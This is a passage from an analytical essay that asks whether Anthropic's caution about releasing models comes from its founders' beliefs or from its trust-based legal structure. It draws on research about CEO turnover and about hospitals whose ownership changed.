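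The company's reason, given in its prospectus and quoted by The Straits Times, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is the selection explanation, because it relies on particular people to protect the mission. A sceptic would answer that founders who want to keep power usually describe themselves this way. But these founders did separate power from wealth to an unusual degree. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% without losing their say over the controlling vote.

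The shares they keep are still worth a lot of money. At the opening price, the shares and options that Financial Express lists for Dario Amodei were worth roughly $27 billion, ignoring the cost of exercising the options, and the 20% he has not pledged would be worth about $5.5 billion. If a delayed model pushed the share price down by 5%, that 20% would lose about $270 million in value. He might not care, but before the listing he and his staff had no daily share price to show them what a delay had cost them.

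Customers add to the pressure. Five of them accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's Greek article on the prospectus, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Losing even one of them to a rival with a newer model would hurt. Anthropic warned investors that competition, the departure of senior people or very fast growth could draw it away from its mission. These are also the main reasons to expect a founder's caution to fade.

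At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. The money from the sale makes this easier to believe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come when serving the public became costly. According to the same report, Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics later accused the company of abandoning it. Google's founders had kept control through supervoting shares, so founder control alone did not protect the company from that accusation.

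The listing's effect on release caution isn't visible yet. Anthropic made its 30 November announcement only 11 days after trading began, and it had already disclosed the training delay in its October prospectus. A fair comparison would need several large releases before and after the listing. OpenAI could serve as the comparison company in a difference-in-differences estimate until its own shares are listed, which will probably happen soon.

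Even several years of data would not show whether founder beliefs or legal form explains Anthropic's caution, because both predict that the company will stay cautious while its founders remain. If it does stay cautious as a listed company, the founders' beliefs may have withstood the pressure, or the trust and the founders' votes may have kept the pressure from reaching them.

### After most of the founders have gone

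The prospectus contains rules for when most of the founders have left. Lichtenberg explains that their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave first. The founders' share has no fixed expiry date, and the trust's share never expires.

When the founders' share ends, the employees' special shares expire too, and so does the combination that, by thezvi's reading, can now overrule the trust. Public shareholders then gain control of the general vote, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The board also divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL.

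Staggered terms make a board slow to replace, which is why companies once used them to discourage hostile takeovers. A seven-member board would be split into groups of two, two and three, elected in different years. While the trust elects a majority, a hostile investor could not win control of the board. The staggering matters more if the trust loses its share. A buyer would then need four seats, and because no single election fills more than three, it would have to win two elections about a year apart. Anthropic also requires directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the trust's share.

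The founders' departures could separate founder beliefs from legal form as explanations for caution, because the people and the legal form would change at different times. Up to four founders can leave without changing the structure. When a fifth leaves, the structure changes, although most of the people running the company may be the same as the month before.

| Stage | Who leads | Legal form | If beliefs explain caution | If legal form explains caution |
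|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four founders leave | Increasingly, successors | Unchanged | Caution falls if the successors worry less | Caution mostly holds |
| A fifth leaves, and the founders' share ends | Nearly the same people as just before | Trust remains; founders' and employees' special votes end | Caution hardly changes | Caution may rise or fall |

The last cell is uncertain because the structure can both block leaders who want to launch and shield leaders who want to wait. If it mainly blocks launches, caution should rise when the founders and employees can no longer overrule the trust. If it mainly shields leaders who want to wait, caution could fall when public shareholders gain control of the general vote, though probably only slightly, because the trust would still choose most of the board.

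The first stage is a good test only if the successors differ from the founders. Founders usually try to hand over to people who think as they do, and if they succeed, both explanations predict that caution will continue. Anthropic would provide a much more informative test if it appointed a chief executive from an ordinary software company who had never shown much concern about AI. If that person held back a profitable model because the board insisted, the founders' beliefs could explain the decision only indirectly, through the trust they designed.

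The legal form also varies slightly in the first stage. If a majority of the remaining founders can direct the special share, two founders could do so once only three were left. A trust may behave differently when it faces two powerful founders instead of seven.

The test may be a long time away. If each founder had a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the first departure would come after about 1.4 years on average and the fifth after about ten. With a 5% chance, the fifth would take about 21 years. But the founders have worked together for so long that their decisions are hardly independent, and a serious quarrel could lead several to leave at once. thezvi expects the founders' share to last until well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. In that case, the trust would get its fullest powers only after the releases for which caution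 mattered most.

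## Evidence on managers and ownership from other industries

Anthropic's founders may stay for decades, so it could be a long time before anyone sees how its trust works without them. Other industries offer much larger samples. Hundreds of chief executives have died in office or moved between companies, and hundreds of American hospitals have switched from nonprofit to for-profit ownership. Studies of these changes don't cover decisions about releasing dangerous models, but they help show how much an organization's conduct changes when its leader or legal form changes.

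### Managers who moved between companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers from one large American company to another, because a manager's habits can't be separated from her company's if she spends her whole career there. If she has run two companies, and both bought more rivals than usual while she was there, the habit may be hers.

The sample covered about 600 companies and slightly over 500 managers between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two companies. For each type of decision, Bertrand and Schoar estimated an equation of this form:

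y = α + γ + βX + λ + ε

Here y is a company's conduct in a given year, such as its spending on research. The term α is whatever affected all companies that year, γ is whatever is permanent about the company, and βX is the effect of changing conditions such as its cash flow. The manager's own contribution is λ, and ε is what remains unexplained. The test was how much more of the variation in y the equation explained once it included λ.

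| Decision or result | Variation explained without managers | Variation explained with managers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Research and development | 78% | 83% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Across all the decisions studied, adding managers raised the explained share by more than four percentage points on average, but the differences between individual managers were large. A manager at the 75th percentile raised a company's return on assets by about three percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about three.

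Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers who moved between companies and found that individual managers help explain how exposed a company is to market-wide swings. Such exposure is a little closer to release caution, though a manager who avoids financial risk for shareholders may still accept risks to the public.

In these equations, γ includes a company's history and location, as well as its legal form if that never changes. Researchers can therefore use the method to look for the influence of managers while holding legal form fixed, but not to measure the effect of legal form.

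### When a board's plan looks like a manager's style

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim that their estimates were causal, because companies don't choose managers at random. Suppose a board decides to grow by buying rivals and hires an executive who has done this at another company. The company then buys several rivals, as it would have under any competent executive. Because she was at both companies when they made acquisitions, the equation attributes the effect of the board's plan to her.

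The same mistake is possible with release caution. A board that had already decided to slow releases might hire a chief executive known for caution. The longer delays would begin when she arrived and would look like a result of her beliefs.

Bertrand and Schoar tested whether companies had begun to change before a new manager came by pretending that each manager had joined her second company three years earlier than she did. Each extra acquisition a year at a manager's first company predicted about half an extra one at her second when they used the true dates. The link disappeared when they used the false dates, so the second company had generally not begun to change before the manager came. They conceded that a board could plan the change first and wait for the right person before starting. Even then, the manager may be essential if the plan would fail under somebody else.

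### Departures that no board chose

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, separated leaders' own influence from boards' plans by using the fact that boards don't decide when a chief executive dies. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and looked at chief executives who left because of death, ill health or, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement.

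If chief executives impose their own styles, companies should change more than usual after losing one by chance, because the successor will have a different style. The 2011 version found no significant sign of this in growth, investment, debt or profitability. The 2013 paper also found that policies varied no more than usual after such departures.

Policies did change more than usual after the other departures, which the board may have influenced. The changes were larger where the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that leaders' styles can matter and that boards consider those styles when choosing leaders. They also found that managers did not carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

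This could help the structural explanation more than it first seems, because the legal form can determine who picks the chief executive, as it did when OpenAI's directors considered Dario Amodei in 2023. Anthropic does not yet provide a test of this, because its founders have led it from the start.

In *Revisiting managerial "style"* (2023), Jarosiewicz and Ross raised a more basic doubt about the 2003 results. They repeated the analysis and generally got weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, and the results were about as strong as those from the real data. One likely reason is that companies' policies drift over time. Almost any five-year stretch at a company will differ somewhat from the rest, and the equation attributes the difference to whichever manager is listed for those years.

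*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), a working paper revised in 2026, offers better evidence that leaders matter. It covers 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Fee and colleagues had used 109 deaths. After a sudden death, the company's share price fell by an average of about 1% over four days, too little to distinguish from chance. But the price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

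Investors' reactions also predicted which companies were more likely to fail, so investors apparently knew which chief executives had been helping. Over the following three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 percentage points less often.

Averaging can't fully explain why Fee and colleagues found so little, since they also looked for unusual variability. But they combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness, and Jenter and colleagues found unusually large swings in operating performance only after sudden deaths. A long illness may give a company time to adjust, or may harm it before the death, so combining the two kinds of death could hide a real effect.

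Founders mattered more than other chief executives. When a founder younger than 59 died suddenly, the share price fell by about 6% on average, and when a founder older than 65 did, it rose by about 7%. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control or be harder to remove, which would amplify the effects of both good and bad founders. If so, a legal form that secures founders' control makes their beliefs matter more, whether cautious or reckless. Supervoting shares secure that control for Musk and Zuckerberg, and the founders' special share secures it at Anthropic.

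Share prices are a poor measure of caution, though. They might rise after the death of a founder who had turned down profitable but dangerous products. The method also compares the dead leader only with the successor. If a board replaced a very cautious founder with someone equally cautious, the company's conduct would hardly change, even if the leaders' caution had been preventing a disaster.

### Three kinds of hospital and one change in payments

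Hospitals are useful for studying legal form because public, nonprofit and for-profit ones do much the same work. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan compared how the three kinds responded when California began paying hospitals more for treating poor patients. He used data on 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995.

The payments started in late 1990, and a hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An average hospital just below this threshold could gain about $3 million the following year by attracting a few more of these patients. The extra money was for Medicaid patients, so uninsured patients remained unprofitable.

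Duggan tested three theories, two of which resemble the two explanations of release caution.

| Theory | Why hospitals would differ | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on taking profits | Managers of a nonprofit can't pay its profits to themselves | Nonprofits respond less to the payments than for-profits | Both responded alike |
| Different people | Nonprofits attract more altruistic managers | Nonprofits spend more of the money on care for the poor | Both mostly saved it |
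| Soft budgets | A local government can take back a public hospital's gains | Public hospitals barely respond | They barely responded |

Duggan rejected both theories. The first is structural, since identical managers would behave differently under different rules. The second is about selection, with different people choosing to work in each kind of hospital.

Both for-profit and nonprofit private hospitals competed for the newly profitable Medicaid patients and continued to avoid the uninsured. Public hospitals treated more than 42% of the state's Medicaid patients before the programme and 29% five years later. Over the same period, their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

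For every $100 received, net worth rose by $85 at nonprofit hospitals and by $100 at for-profit ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Neither kind spent the money on new buildings or equipment. Local governments cut their subsidies to public hospitals by about as much as those hospitals received.

California set the payments but did not assign hospitals their type of ownership, so the three kinds of hospital may have differed in ways the data missed, such as how much competition they faced. The admissions test also doesn't separate financial motives from charitable ones very clearly, because a nonprofit that wanted to help the poor would also have admitted more Medicaid patients. How hospitals used the extra money is better evidence, although a well-meaning hospital might have saved it for later. Duggan also notes that hospitals receive fewer donations than typical nonprofits,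 so other nonprofits may behave less like businesses.

Still, Duggan's results are a reason not to expect much from nonprofit status alone. Legal form did matter for public hospitals, because it determined who got the money. An AI developer's structure might also matter more if it changed who gains from a launch. OpenAI's old cap on investors' profits did this to some extent, but Anthropic's trust doesn't, since investors and staff still benefit if a new model raises the value of their shares. However, a hospital's nonprofit status did not come with a committee whose job was to stop dangerous treatments, so we can't infer from his results what OpenAI's safety committee can do.

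### Hospitals that became for-profit

According to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014), Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that did not. They used records from 2002 to 2010.

The converted hospitals' finances improved. But Joynt and her colleagues found no link between conversion and quality of care, death rates or the proportion of poor or minority patients (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*). Jha concluded from this that profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care (Harvard Gazette, *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health*, 2014).

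The main weakness of the comparison is that hospitals chose to convert, and those that did were struggling. According to the Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016), an opinion page in a local newspaper, the researchers matched hospitals by size, location and teaching status. Hospitals alike in all three can still have very different finances.

Suppose a hospital usually earns a 1% margin but converts after losing 4% in a bad year. If its margin would have returned to 1% anyway, anyone who simply compared margins before and after would wrongly credit the conversion with a gain of five percentage points. Adding a comparison group of matched hospitals that had not had a bad year would do little to correct this.

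Two effects may also have cancelled each other out. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) describes the fear that converted hospitals will cut unprofitable services that their communities value, and the hope that greater efficiency will improve both finances and community benefits. It also cites evidence that a hospital's finances affect its investment and clinical decisions. After converting, a struggling hospital might therefore pursue profit more aggressively but also be better able to afford good care, so its patients' death rate might not change.

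Even if the conversions changed nothing for patients, nonprofit status might still matter at other nonprofits. A hospital close to bankruptcy may already be controlling its spending tightly, so its nonprofit status makes little difference. The study measures the effect of nonprofit status at hospitals that gave it up, and the effect may have been larger at those that kept it.

Earlier results were less reassuring. According to The Incidental Economist, data from the 1990s generally linked hospital conversions to higher margins and higher mortality. The later study is larger than most studies of AI developers could ever be, but it covers only one period, and different buyers may have run the hospitals differently in the 1990s.

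A simple comparison of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals gives a much worse impression of the for-profits. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing was unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. The for-profit hospitals were also less likely to be large or to be major teaching hospitals, so we can't attribute the whole 17-point gap to ownership. The gap doesn't directly contradict the conversion study, because a hospital can have overworked nurses and average death rates.

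Privatising a public hospital seems to change more. SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose* describes later research by Duggan and others, who found that newly privatised hospitals admitted 8.5% fewer patients. Full-time staff fell by 8% on average and employed doctors by 30%, though the number of nurses stayed about the same. Governments may sell hospitals they would otherwise have had to shrink, so part of the decline might have happened anyway. But the pattern fits Duggan's earlier finding that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ more from public hospitals than from each other.

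### Foundation owners and benefit corporations

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and Hershey, the American chocolate maker, look like better precedents for Anthropic than any hospital. Both have ordinary investors, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls one and the Hershey Trust controls the other.

Fried and Reiter argue that these companies are poor precedents because their controlling owners' missions conflict little with investors' interests. A foundation that depends on dividends for its charitable work wants the company to make money, just as other shareholders do. It may be more patient than they are, but it has no general reason to keep a profitable drug or chocolate bar off the market, whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to consider withholding a profitable new model.

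Even a very good study of Danish foundation-owned companies might find that they borrow less or keep their chief executives longer without showing what matters most here, which is whether any foundation had made a company give up a large profit to protect outsiders. The study would also have to account for founders' choices, because a founder who leaves his company to a foundation has probably been running it differently for years. It would also have to account for foundations that ruined their companies and so no longer have companies to study.

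The OpenAI Foundation falls between the two models, since it has a safety mission but also gains when OpenAI's value rises. Evidence from Novo Nordisk or Hershey would therefore be more useful for understanding the Foundation's financial interests than for understanding its safety committee.

Becoming a public benefit corporation is a smaller change than giving control to a foundation, and it is unclear whether the change affects what a company does. Simply comparing adopters with other companies would give a distorted answer, because companies that choose this form already differ from those that don't. Tracking adopters over time would not fully solve this, because owners whose views change may change the legal form and the company's conduct at the same time.

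American states introduced benefit corporations in different years, so researchers could compare all the companies in states that had just allowed the status, including those that did not adopt it, with similar companies in states that had not. Owners' beliefs would then be less likely to distort the result, but few companies in any state adopt the status, so the average effect might be too small to detect. For AI developers, the study would also need to separate companies whose charters merely mention a public benefit, as xAI's once did, from those with overseers who can enforce it.

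### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The studies of leaders probably apply best to succession. Fee and colleagues found large changes when boards could choose a new chief executive, and an AI developer's board could do the same when a founder left. It is less clear how much Anthropic would change if it lost a founder now. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 4% after sudden deaths at companies that had listed within the previous six years. They fell by 6.7% in the smallest third of companies but rose by 1.6% in the largest third. Anthropic is newly listed but very large, and six other founders would remain.

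There are too few AI developers to repeat the studies of managers. Bertrand and Schoar had data on more than 500 managers who moved between companies, whereas Amodei's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is close to a sample of one. The randomised test by Jarosiewicz and Ross suggests that convincing patterns can appear by chance even with hundreds of managers. That should lower confidence in any argument that rests mainly on the similarity between the decisions to hold back GPT-2 and Claude.

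Rare disasters are harder to study than hospital deaths, which happen often enough for researchers to compare rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, and that a good trust halves this to 1%. If researchers followed five developers for ten years (50 developer-years), the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 36% without trusts and 61% with them, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that trusts work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need roughly 2,300 developer-years with trusts and as many without them.

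Researchers could instead count delayed releases, which are more common. But a trust that mattered only in an emergency might have no effect on ordinary delays. Similarly, a hospital's legal form might not affect its usual death rate but could affect whether it stays open during an epidemic. Similar everyday decisions at nonprofits and for-profits are therefore weak evidence about overseers whose main task is to prevent extreme events.

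AI developers' need for money makes the hospital results more worrying in one respect. Hospitals tended to give up nonprofit status when they were struggling financially, and OpenAI's leaders tried to end nonprofit control when they wanted more investment. Such a structure may be hardest to keep when a company badly needs money and investors can demand changes in return. A nonprofit hospital can live on payments from patients and insurers, but an AI developer has to raise billions of dollars before a new model earns anything. Investors can therefore insist on a weaker structure long before the developer has a dangerous model to hold back.
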